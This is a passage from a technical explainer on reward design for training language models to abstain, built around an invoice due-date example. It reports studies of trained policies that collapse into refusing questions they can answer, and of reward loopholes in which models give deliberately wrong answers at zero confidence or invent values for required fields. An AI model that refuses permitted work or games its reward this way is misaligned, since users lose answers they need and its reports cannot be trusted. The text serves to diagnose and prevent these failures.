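If every email had its own $v$, this would work. With a small $\beta$, the policy would end up answering the emails above the threshold and leaving the others blank. But a language model uses the same parameters for all emails. Suppose λ is 4.5 and 80 out of 100 emails say only "Payment terms as usual", so the policy guesses and is right 25% of the time. The other 20 state the date, and the policy gets 95% of them right. Answering earns −3.1 points on average for the vague emails and +0.7 for the clear ones. If the policy hardly distinguishes between them at first, the combined push is

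$$0.8 \times (-3.125) + 0.2 \times 0.725 \approx -2.36$$

and the answer rate falls for both kinds.

The policy could still learn the difference, but the factor $a(1-a)$ shrinks as the answer rate falls. It is 0.25 when the policy answers half the emails and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of them. A policy that almost never gives a date gets almost no evidence that dates from clear emails earn points.

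The KL anchor is meant to prevent this drift, but the same factor multiplies its pull. Suppose the starting model answered 88% of emails and the policy now answers 1%. With $\beta$ = 0.001, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, the anchor's term in the brackets is 0.007, while the reward's is 2.36. The usual divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so if the policy never answers, the dates it no longer writes add nothing to the penalty. The penalty for total refusal is only $\beta \log(1/0.12)$, about 0.002 points. The reverse divergence, which averages over the starting model's responses, would grow without limit as the answer rate approached zero, which would keep the rate above zero.

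The reward curve doesn't show whether the model is moving towards blanket refusal. In the example, the average reward rises from about −2.1 towards zero, which looks like steady improvement. Che and colleagues prove that under their conditions the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. To detect blanket refusal, a developer should also plot the answer rate on emails that clearly state the date.

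The collapse into blanket refusal needs three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, abstention must be an action the policy can choose, and the prompts must share parameters through a signal of limited range, so that the policy can't quickly separate prompts it should answer from those it shouldn't. In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one condition prevents the collapse.

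### How GRPO loses the penalty

GRPO adds a problem of its own when answers become rare. Take eight responses to one email, seven blank and one with a wrong date. The scores are seven zeros and $-\lambda$, so the mean is $-\lambda/8$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sqrt{7}/8$. The wrong date gets the advantage

$$\frac{-\lambda + \lambda/8}{\lambda\sqrt{7}/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

and λ cancels out. A developer who raises the penalty from 1 to 9 changes nothing in such a group.

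A single right date among seven blanks gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{7}$, and a single wrong one gets $-\sqrt{7}$. The average advantage of a lone answer is therefore $(2p-1)\sqrt{7}$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.5. With λ = 4.5, the model should answer only when $p$ is above 0.82, but on average GRPO reinforces a lone date with a 70% chance of being right.

When answers are more common, the penalty takes effect again and lowers the answer rate. For emails with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.82, the two effects balance at roughly one answer per group. The group size, not λ, then determines how often the policy answers these emails.

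Some variants of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation, which restores the penalty but doesn't stop the drift towards refusal. Another common remedy is to discard groups whose scores are all equal and sample new ones. Che and colleagues show that this leaves the average effect of the reward per generated response unchanged. If the policy answers once in a thousand attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no answer, so training discards over a hundred groups for each useful one.

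### Refusal on questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions and λ = 4.5. In the training mixture, 80% of the questions were ones the model got right 15 to 35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. They used RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other scores in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's lost penalty can't explain the result.

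On 500 separate questions from the high-accuracy group, the median answer probability fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The policy could still produce the right answers, and was correct 94 to 97% of the time when forced to answer.

A control run removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty on those questions. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout, so the hard questions had made the policy stop answering the easy ones. The measured gradients, which determine the size of each update, also fit the theory. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor's gradient was below one billionth, while the reward gradient in the control run was 108.

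A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model went differently. When given the option to refuse, the model initially answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Its median answer probability fell to around 0.0001 within ten steps and stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps, then returned to 1.0 by about step 7,900. The average recovered only to 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. The theory allows for this kind of recovery but predicts that its timing varies enormously. A developer with a normal training budget would probably have stopped long before then.

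Both models belong to one family, and the researchers built the training mixture to lose points on average. They didn't test refusals in free text, where the decision may be spread over many tokens. This matters less for the invoice assistant because constrained decoding permits little besides a quotation mark or `null` after `"due_date":`. That is close to the two-symbol choice in the experiment.

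TruthRL reduced wrong answers with a similar reward and didn't collapse. Che and colleagues give several possible reasons. TruthRL used λ = 1, so it made no difference that GRPO replaces the penalty with 1. Its training data included retrieved web pages, which may have made answering earn more reward on average than refusing. They add that a rising reward doesn't by itself rule out a collapse. The explanation about web pages fits the main CRAG test, where the starting model was right on about 53% of the questions it answered, just above the threshold of 50%. It fits the tests without web pages less well, because Qwen2.5-7B started with far more wrong answers than right ones there and still answered some questions after training. Evidently, training doesn't always end in blanket refusal when answering earns less reward on average than refusing.

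A developer can check for the risk of blanket refusal before training by scoring the starting model as if it answered everything. If the average score is negative, remedies include lowering λ, adding more answerable emails to the training data, or using a different kind of reward.

### Always answer, and report a confidence

Che and colleagues recommend removing the option to abstain during training. The policy always gives its best answer and a probability that it is right, such as `{"due_date": "2026-04-30", "confidence": 0.64}`. The application replaces the date with `null` if the confidence is below the threshold, here 0.82. If a rise in the cost of a wrong date raises λ to 9, the accounts department changes the threshold to 0.90 without retraining the model.

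A confidence report works only if the policy reports its confidence honestly, and many obvious rewards would train it not to. Suppose a right date earned $c$ points, where $c$ is the reported confidence, and a wrong one lost $c$. If the date has probability $p$ of being right, the average score would be $(2p-1)c$, so the policy would score highest by claiming 100% whenever $p$ is above 0.5.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, avoids this. It is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, $(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Its average is

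$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The report affects only the squared term, which is smallest when $c = p$. If the policy has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while reporting 95% gives 0.27. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The gradient doesn't fade as it does for abstention, because the policy answers every question and each answer provides evidence about $p$.

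The other term, $p(1-p)$, creates a loophole. It is 0.21 for a date that is right 70% of the time but zero for one that is certainly wrong. A policy trained only on the Brier score can therefore do best by returning 1 January 1900 for every email with a confidence of 0. The reward has to include points for being right. If a right answer earns $\alpha$ points and the policy reports honestly, the average reward is

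$$\alpha p - p(1-p) = p^2 + (\alpha - 1)p$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this falls as $p$ rises from 0 to 0.5, so the policy gains by getting hard questions wrong more often. With $\alpha = 1$, it rises everywhere, but only very slowly near $p = 0$. Che and colleagues therefore recommend $\alpha$ above 1 and used 2.

In the experiment, a small added layer computed the confidence from the model's internal state after the prompt. At first, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have answered only 47% of a group of questions that it got right more than 90% of the time. After it was trained on the same mixture that had caused the collapse, its coverage was about 80%, and its accuracy had risen from 43% to 69%. The 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in its single run.

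### RLCR and the danger of too little credit for being right

The best-known reward of this type is RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model writes its confidence as part of the response, and the reward is

$$r = Y - (Y-c)^2$$

which is the formula above with $\alpha = 1$. A right date with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong one with 10% confidence earns −0.01. Damani and colleagues proved that the best policy under this reward is both accurate and honest about its confidence.

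RLCR is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. Tan and colleagues show that a whole family of sound confidence rewards results from averaging the penalty rule over many thresholds $t$. A policy that reports $c$ gets the score for answering at every threshold below $c$ and the score for abstaining, zero, at every threshold above it. If each threshold has the weight $2(1-t)$, the rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

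$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

which is exactly RLCR. So RLCR in effect trains the policy for all penalties at once, while the three-score reward trains it for one.

Tan and colleagues also trained models with rewards that lack this property. They compared them on maths problems and on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of text questions from which they randomly removed some sources. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy in percent.

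| Reward | Text, easy | Text, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 41.9 | 32.3 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 20.3 | 39.8 | 31.2 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 61.1 | 19.2 | 29.2 | 31.7 |

When the Brier score was the only reward, the policy stopped giving right answers altogether. When the Brier score's weight was doubled instead, an honest attempt at a question with a 30% chance of success earned −0.12 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earned 0. As expected from this incentive, accuracy on the text questions fell by about a sixth on the easy ones and by more than half on the hard ones. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did almost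 no harm on BigMath, so testing on one dataset can miss the problem.

Several rewards avoid this incentive, but some penalise a report that is 20 points too high more than one that is 20 points too low, and others do the reverse. The trained models mostly leaned in the expected direction. Models trained only for correctness were the most overconfident, while on BigMath those trained with RLCR's reward or the Brier–log hybrid had confidence close to their accuracy. The hybrid is the most cautious reward in the comparison, which may suit invoices, but training with it gave about ten points lower accuracy on DeepMath than training with RLCR. RLCR therefore seems the better default, and raising the application's threshold can add caution.

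The developer also has to decide what counts as a right answer when the email contains no date. If the supplier confirms that the company has already paid, `null` is correct and deserves high confidence. If the date is in a contract the policy hasn't seen, the grader could accept `null` or require a guess with low confidence. Tan and colleagues leave this choice open. For the invoice assistant, requiring the guess makes more sense because accepting `null` would let the policy abstain again.

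### "Sure" or "unsure" instead of a number

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) presents FiSCoRe, a method in which the model adds only the word "sure" or "unsure" to its answer. FiSCoRe samples ten responses to each question and uses a small language model to group answers with the same meaning. A response earns the confidence reward if it says "sure" and its group has at least five members, or "unsure" and its group has fewer. Correct answers and correct formatting earn separate rewards. The application treats "unsure" as an abstention.

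An and Xu trained Llama-3-8B on Pararel, a set of questions about factual relations, and also tested it on three other question sets. They combined two F1 scores, one for answering questions the starting model knew and one for abstaining on questions it didn't. The next table shows the combined score out of 100. The middle row shows results for GRPO with a single uncertainty measure for each question.

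| Method | Pararel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| GRPO, one uncertainty measure per question | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| FiSCoRe | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning did best on the kind of question it was trained on but much worse on other kinds. FiSCoRe's performance dropped less, which matters for an assistant that will receive emails from new suppliers.

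When An and Xu removed the reward for right answers, the model abstained on almost every question. Ten different wrong answers, all marked "unsure", earned the full confidence reward. The Brier score has the same loophole despite its different formula, so any confidence reward should be tested with deliberately wrong answers marked as uncertain.

FiSCoRe also measures certainty by agreement, so it rewards "sure" for a wrong date if most of the responses share it. The method already needs the correct answers for its accuracy reward, so a developer could use them to score the confidence too. The cut-off is half the group, so "sure" doesn't correspond directly to a threshold such as 0.82.

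### Confidence and commitment

Even a well-designed reward has to overcome a model's tendency to state a confidence percentage that reflects how firmly it has settled on an answer more than whether the answer is right. Che and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on this tendency by Kumaran and colleagues, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

Rewards based on actual correctness can counteract this, because the model loses points for each confident wrong date. Tan and colleagues found on BigMath that written percentages can become fairly accurate after such training. Che and colleagues instead read the confidence from the model's internal state, so their results don't show whether a percentage inside a JSON object would work equally well. A developer can check the percentages by grouping held-out emails by reported confidence. About nine in ten of the dates reported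 at around 90% should be right. If fewer are right for emails from new suppliers, the threshold for those emails should be higher.

### Training the abstain action after all

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps abstention as an action but changes what training maximises. A success scores 1, a safe fallback such as abstaining scores $k$, and an error scores 0. Answering has the higher expected score when $p$ is above $k$, so $k$ is the threshold, and $k = 0.8$ corresponds to λ = 4.

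The same collapse occurred with ordinary methods. In a maze game, a small neural network could reach a goal or retreat to an easily reached safe square. With $k = 0.4$, the network retreated every time within a few updates under both GRPO and RLOO, although every maze was solvable. With RLOO and $k = 0.1$, it almost never retreated. Only a narrow range of scores produced anything useful. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained on maths with RLOO and $k = 0.4$ also ended up always abstaining.

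Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

$$(1-k)\log P(\text{success}) + k\log\bigl(1 - P(\text{error})\bigr)$$

for each prompt. The logarithm of the success probability falls without limit as successes disappear, so total refusal is no longer a comfortable place to stop. Take eight responses with $k = 0.8$. If one is right and seven are blank, the right one gets an advantage of +0.175, the same as under RLOO-style scoring with the group mean subtracted. If one is wrong and seven are blank, the wrong one gets −0.1 instead of −0.7. Near total refusal, the method punishes rare errors much less and so keeps the policy trying.

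This protection depends on right answers turning up in the sample, because a group with eight blanks still contributes nothing. Arora and colleagues found that more responses per prompt helped, particularly at high values of $k$. The objective also doesn't reproduce the threshold rule exactly. If a policy's answers to a prompt are right with probability $p$ below $k$, setting the derivative to zero gives a best answer rate of $(1-k)/(1-p)$, whereas under the threshold rule it would never answer. With $k = 0.8$ and $p = 0.25$, the policy would answer 27% of the time and be wrong in 20% of all its responses.

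The measured results are still strong. Arora and colleagues trained one model for five values of $k$ at once, with a sentence in each prompt saying how cautious to be. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, the most cautious wording lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. On AbstentionBench, which covers subjects outside maths, the combined F1 score for abstention rose from 0.47 with a fairly optimistic wording to 0.68 with the most cautious one. Mohamadi and colleagues had found that a model trained with several stated penalties barely changed its behaviour between them, so the objective may matter as much as the wording.

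They also compared GracefulRL with RLCR plus a confidence threshold. At every level of caution, GracefulRL gave more correct answers with the same number of errors or fewer. This is the best evidence so far against moving abstention out of training, but it doesn't show why GracefulRL did better. Even at $k = 0$, GracefulRL maximises the logarithm of success, which gives extra weight to rarely solved problems and may by itself make the model better at solving problems. The RLCR baseline also used $\alpha = 1$ and written percentages, not the higher weight and internal readout of Che and colleagues.

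The advantage of a trained fallback is clearer when the model takes several steps. In Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, a model trained only to win won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. A model that also received a reward of $k = 0.5$ for surviving without finishing won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Reporting confidence in one final answer doesn't directly help here, because the model has to decide at every move whether to continue.

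An invoice assistant gives one answer per field, so it could use either approach. GracefulRL needs no extra field and never writes a date that the application then has to hide, but its caution can be adjusted only through the wordings used in training. If the model reports its confidence instead, the accounts department can choose any threshold and set a different one for each supplier.

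## Using a separate model to decide which answers are shown

A second model, the scorer, can provide the confidence estimate instead of the answering model. It reads the email and the proposed due date and estimates the probability that the date is right. As with a confidence report, the application shows the date only if the estimate is above the threshold. This design, known as selective prediction, enforces the rule outside the policy, as constrained decoding does for the format. The scorer is a trained grader, but no policy trains against its score, so none can learn to exploit its mistakes.

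### How the scorer reaches an estimate

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, built a scorer for Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that answered factual questions from memory. They started from P(True), the model's own check of its answer. The model computes a number for each of the words "True" and "False", and the difference between these numbers, $z$, gives the estimate

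$$\hat p = \sigma(\alpha z + \beta)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Calibration means choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that the estimates match how often the answers are actually right, here on 500 separate questions. Suppose $z$ is 4 for the date 30 April. Without calibration, the estimate would be 98%. If calibration gives $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = -0.3$, it drops to 79%, which is below the invoice threshold of 82%, so the application leaves the field blank.

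Calibration doesn't change how answers rank. To improve the ranking, Terven and colleagues trained an adapter. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and code labelled all 8,000 as right or wrong by comparing them with lists of accepted answers. The adapter learned to predict the label from the question and the answer alone. The researchers then calibrated the adapter, which they call a selector, on the same 500 questions. The adapter is small, but it runs on top of the full 14-billion-parameter model.

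### The selector and four trained policies

For comparison, Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the model itself when to write "IDK". At a threshold $\tau$, a correct answer scored $1-\tau$, a wrong answer scored $-\tau$ and an abstention scored 0. These are the scores from the earlier penalty rule multiplied by $1-\tau$.

They tested four versions of the training, with three runs of each. Version A compared sampled responses in groups of four, and version B in groups of eight. Both used one threshold per question. Version C trained each question at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. Version D had the same prompts as C, but its reward always used 0.75. The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training. The table averages utility (the points scored) and coverage over both test thresholds, and "wrong" is the share of all given answers that were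 wrong.

| Method | TriviaQA: points per 100 questions | Coverage (%) | Wrong (%) | NQ-Open: points per 100 questions | Coverage (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −14.12 | 79.4 | 42.9 | −27.86 | 57.1 | 74.1 |
| Policy A | −0.94 | 27.5 | 28.7 | −3.81 | 12.8 | 55.6 |
| Policy B | −0.12 | 31.0 | 25.7 | −3.56 | 12.5 | 54.1 |
| Policy C | 0.91 | 27.6 | 22.1 | −2.25 | 10.0 | 48.5 |
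| Policy D | −2.67 | 46.3 | 31.0 | −7.69 | 23.4 | 58.5 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 2.42 | 20.2 | 23.0 | −3.08 | 10.7 | 63.6 |
| Selector | 4.25 | 30.9 | 14.5 | −1.20 | 9.5 | 43.0 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector's main advantages over calibrated P(True) were fewer errors at a threshold of 0.65 and more answers at 0.85. At 0.65, both methods answered about 41% of the questions, but 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% for P(True). At 0.85, the selector answered 20.9% of the questions and was wrong on 11.3% of those, while P(True) answered only two of 2,000.

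The score at a single threshold is

$$\text{utility} = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{risk} - \tau)$$

where risk is the share of answers that are wrong. For P(True) at 0.65, this gives $0.402 \times (1 - 0.230 - 0.65) \approx 0.048$, or 4.8 points per 100 questions. The selector scored 7.7. At 0.85 it scored only 0.8, because 88.7% of its answers were right, which is barely above the threshold.

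Terven and colleagues also used the 8,000 labels to refit the original P(True) score without training an adapter. Refitting brought no improvement, so the selector's advantage came from learning to recognise right answers better, not just from having more labels for calibration.

None of the changes to reinforcement learning produced a consistent gain. Using the requested threshold in the reward (C) instead of a fixed one (D) added 3.6 points per 100 questions on average, but the uncertainty ranged from −2.2 to +8.4, and D scored higher in one of the three runs. This may be partly because the threshold often has no effect on training. If all eight responses to a question are answers, the reward subtracts the same $\tau$ from each, and subtracting the group's average cancels it.

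The training budgets were unequal, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention. The selector was trained on 2,000 questions and each policy on only 504, a number the researchers had halved to save time. Even so, a policy run took about two hours and a selector run about 40 minutes. For a developer with one processor and a few thousand labelled answers, the selector is the better first attempt.

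### A new dataset and a strict grader

On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, Terven and colleagues used the selector without recalibrating it. It beat P(True) but scored worse than always abstaining. It still ranked answers fairly well, scoring a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65% for P(True). But its estimates were too high for the new questions, and 34% of the answers that passed a threshold of 0.85 were marked wrong. Refitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a few hundred such questions might have corrected this, but the researchers didn't try it.

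Some of those "wrong" answers were probably right. The grader required an exact match with a listed answer, apart from minor differences in form. In an audit of 150 responses, 40 of the 62 that the grader had marked wrong were right in meaning. ChatGPT proposed the audit labels, and one person checked them all while looking at the accepted answers. The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so its error rate doesn't apply to the whole test.

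Correcting the audited labels barely changed the selector's lead over P(True) on TriviaQA, from 1.83 to 1.80 points per 100 questions. On NQ-Open, it raised the selector's score from −1.20 to −0.40, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. Only 75 of the audited responses came from NQ-Open, so a full regrading might remove the remaining loss. The same strict matching labelled the selector's training examples, so the selector may have learned to reject correct answers with unusual wording.

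### Abstention without a reward for abstaining

The answering model can still benefit from training, as long as the training concerns only its answers. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model with GRPO, giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then fit a scorer and withhold answers with low scores. Training never rewards abstention, so it doesn't push the model towards refusing every question.

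Their most consistent scorer was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the last token of its answer. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. A model that answers fewer questions can easily have a lower error rate, so they set the filter's threshold to let through exactly as many answers as each competing method gave. The table shows the average percentage of given answers that were wrong.

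| Competing method | Its own errors | Probe on the starting model | Probe after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, abstention score 0 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |

Filtering the untrained model's answers was enough to beat R-Tuning. The results for TruthRL were much closer. Across three abstention scores, accuracy training plus the probe had fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The lead came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, but TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 points on the other two models.

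Zhang and colleagues also worked out why TruthRL beats a filter on the starting model. If a method answers a share $c$ of the questions, its error rate is

$$\text{risk} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

where $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate on all questions. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the right ones it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the starting model had got wrong.

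With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, both methods answered 72.7% of the questions. TruthRL was wrong on 16.2% of them and the filter on 22.1%. This filter used semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. $G_{\text{ans}}$ was 6.1 points for TruthRL and zero for the filter, while $G_{\text{dis}}$ was 86.2% for TruthRL and 86.8% for the filter, so TruthRL's whole lead came from better answers. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and dataset, the two methods were also about equally good at choosing which questions to leave unanswered.

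Training a model for accuracy can make its own confidence signals less reliable, particularly in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe fitted after training largely corrected for this, so a developer should fit the scorer after training the answering model and refit it whenever that model changes.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, found a similar pattern on maths problems with a strict limit on response length. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty of λ = 1 got 29.4% of the problems right and 10.2% wrong. A model trained only for correctness, whose answers were then filtered, got 33.9% right and 7.1% wrong. The penalised model ran out of tokens, which isn't penalised, on 58% of the problems, compared with 36% for the correctness-only model. But on harder problems with a longer limit, filtering the penalised model's answers kept four percentage points more right answers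 than filtering the correctness-only model's. Training only for correctness is therefore a sensible default, but it doesn't always produce the best answers to filter.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

A threshold on $\hat p$ is only as reliable as the calibration of $\hat p$. Conformal methods instead choose a cut-off that limits errors even if the scorer is poor. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies these methods to language models, using agreement among sampled responses as the score.

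Chen and Li score a single response by the probabilities of its least likely tokens. Suppose the developer has 300 emails with known due dates and wants to show a wrong date for at most 6.5% of new emails. The method ranks the wrong dates by confidence and sets the cut-off so that at most 18 pass. The chance that a new email produces a wrong date that passes is then at most 19/301, or 6.3%. This limit holds even if the scorer is poor, but the application then withholds more correct dates.

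The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the application leaves blank. On the harder maths problems, Chen and Li's filter cut wrong answers from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems and still showed right answers to 16.7%. That meets the target, but about a quarter of the answers shown were wrong. An accounts department that needs each stated date to have an 82% chance of being right would need a different rule. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the share of wrong answers can exceed the target with a particular set. In Chen and Li's tests, 28 of 36 settings met the target.

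The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration emails and the new ones could swap places without changing the statistics. Emails drawn at random from the same suppliers satisfy this, but emails from a new supplier may not. When Chen and Li applied cut-offs from one maths dataset to another, their smaller model's filter let every valid answer through, and 9.8% to 12.8% of the problems received wrong answers, against a target of 6.5%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, moved the cut-off to a new dataset in 16 tests, and the error rate among the answers shown exceeded the 10% limit in 14.

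Kotte also gives a quick way to check whether a target is practical. If a share $\mu$ of all answers is wrong and at most a share $\alpha$ of those shown may be wrong, even a perfect scorer has to withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of the answers. With 30% of due dates wrong and a limit of 10%, that is 22%. In Kotte's tests, the error rate was only 3% for extracting JSON fields, so the limit required no abstention. It was 80% for NQ-Open questions, which meant withholding at least 78% of the answers. An invoice total stated in the email is probably closer to the first case, and a due date the model has to guess is closer to the second.

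### Choosing between a selector and a trained policy

A trained policy uses less compute per answer than a selector because it needs no scorer and can abstain in a few tokens. With a selector, the model has to generate every answer, including those the application withholds. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained adds a second pass through a 14-billion-parameter model, and semantic entropy adds ten more responses. A probe adds almost no compute, but it needs the model's internal activations, which a company using a hosted model usually can't get. In Kotte's tests, a score computed from token probabilities, which takes little compute, ranked JSON extractions better than agreement among samples did, though agreement was better for factual questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) avoids training by having a second model challenge each answer before accepting or rejecting it, which makes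 the exchange longer.

The selector's threshold is much easier to change than a trained policy's. On 200 TriviaQA questions, raising the selector's threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 cut its coverage from 45.7% to 1.3%. Asking policy C for the same change in its prompt cut coverage only from 29.8% to 24.5%. Retraining TruthRL with different abstention scores moved coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. Trained policies aren't always this hard to adjust, since TruthRL's developers had seen a wider range on CRAG and GracefulRL responded well to cautious wordings. A model that reports its own confidence can be adjusted in the same way as a selector, and *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models to report confidence so that as many answers as possible are kept at a chosen level of risk.

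Neither approach transfers reliably to new kinds of questions. On NQ-Open, the selector and all four policies lost points, though the selector lost the fewest. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so their results don't show how well a probe transfers. For invoices from new suppliers, the department would need labelled emails for either approach, but recalibrating a selector takes far less work than retraining a policy.

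If the scorer's estimate is too high, a wrong date enters the records, and if it is too low, a clerk spends two minutes filling in a date that the model had already found. The application can store the withheld dates and compare a sample of them with the payment records to see whether the threshold is too strict. This check isn't possible when the policy itself abstains, because it then outputs no date.

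A scorer built on the answering model can learn from payment-record labels to reject dates based on that model's false assumptions, if the training set includes enough emails that lead to such dates.

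## Combining format, abstention and content scores

Training the invoice assistant on both rules produces at least two scores for each response. A JSON checker gives a format score $f$, and a comparison with the payment records gives a content score $c$, which includes the score for abstaining. GRPO needs a single number, so developers usually combine the scores in one of four ways.

| Method | Reward |
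|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $w_f f + w_c c$ |
| Gate | $c$ if the format is right, otherwise 0 |
| Product | $f \times c$ |
| Schedule | $f$ early in training, $c$ later |

### A format point that pays for an invented date

Suppose the reward is $f + c$. The format score $f$ is 1 if the object fits the schema and 0 otherwise. The content score $c$ is +1 for a correct date, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for `null`.

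If the schema requires a date string, a `null` fails the format check and scores 0. An invented date scores 1 for format and, if it has probability $p$ of being right, an average of $2p - 1$ for content, for a total of $2p$. Inventing a date therefore scores higher on average than abstaining at any $p$ above zero, even though both graders are working correctly. If the schema also permits `null`, abstaining scores 1 and the threshold for answering returns to 0.5.

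A developer can run the same check on any combination. Let $R$, $N$ and $W$ be the total rewards for a right date, a `null` and a wrong date. Answering pays when

$$p > \frac{N - W}{R - W}$$

The table applies this to three sums, with an error penalty λ of 1 or 4.5.

| Reward | $R$ | $N$ | $W$ | Threshold, λ = 1 | Threshold, λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema requires a date | 2 | 0 | 1 − λ | 0 | 0.64 |
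| Schema permits `null` | 2 | 1 | 1 − λ | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Format point only for a right date | 2 | 0 | −λ | 0.33 | 0.69 |

A strict penalty reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. With λ = 4.5 and a required date, the assistant would still state dates that have a 70% chance of being right, even though the accounts department wants those dates left blank.

Required fields also cause fabrication in models not trained on such a reward. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked thirteen models the same question about the same input and changed only the answer format. The inputs, such as a support ticket for a call that nobody had transcribed, didn't contain the answer. With required fields, ten of the thirteen models made up an answer every time. In four of six models, the schema overrode a direct instruction not to infer sentiment.

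Usman also ran five open models under constrained decoding with an escape token that was always allowed. On the three fields where the models fabricated answers, they chose the token in none of 203 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Permitting `null` corrects the reward, but training may therefore have almost no `null` responses to reinforce. Usman, an independent researcher, ran the experiment alone on inputs built to have no answer, and it didn't measure how much further a format point would push a policy toward fabrication during training.

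### Weighted sums

Summing the scores lets the policy raise its total reward by improving any one of them, so it usually learns the easiest one first. For JSON output, that tends to be the format score. The weights in the sum are hard to choose by hand, so Mu and colleagues fitted theirs to ranked examples.

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* trains a small model to inspect the steps of another agent that has strayed from its task and decide whether to undo them or call a human. The model's reward is the sum of nine scores. Eight come from code that checks tags, length and JSON. The ninth comes from a 14-billion-parameter judge model, which ignores formatting and gives 1 for a concrete, correct answer, 0.5 for a generic one and 0 for an empty or made-up one. The table shows the average scores on 100 test prompts.

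| Score | Granite 3.3 2B, before | After | Qwen2.5 1.5B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 3.68 | 5.15 | 0.56 | 4.80 |
| Correct JSON field names | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Permitted JSON values | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Judge (weight 1.0) | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

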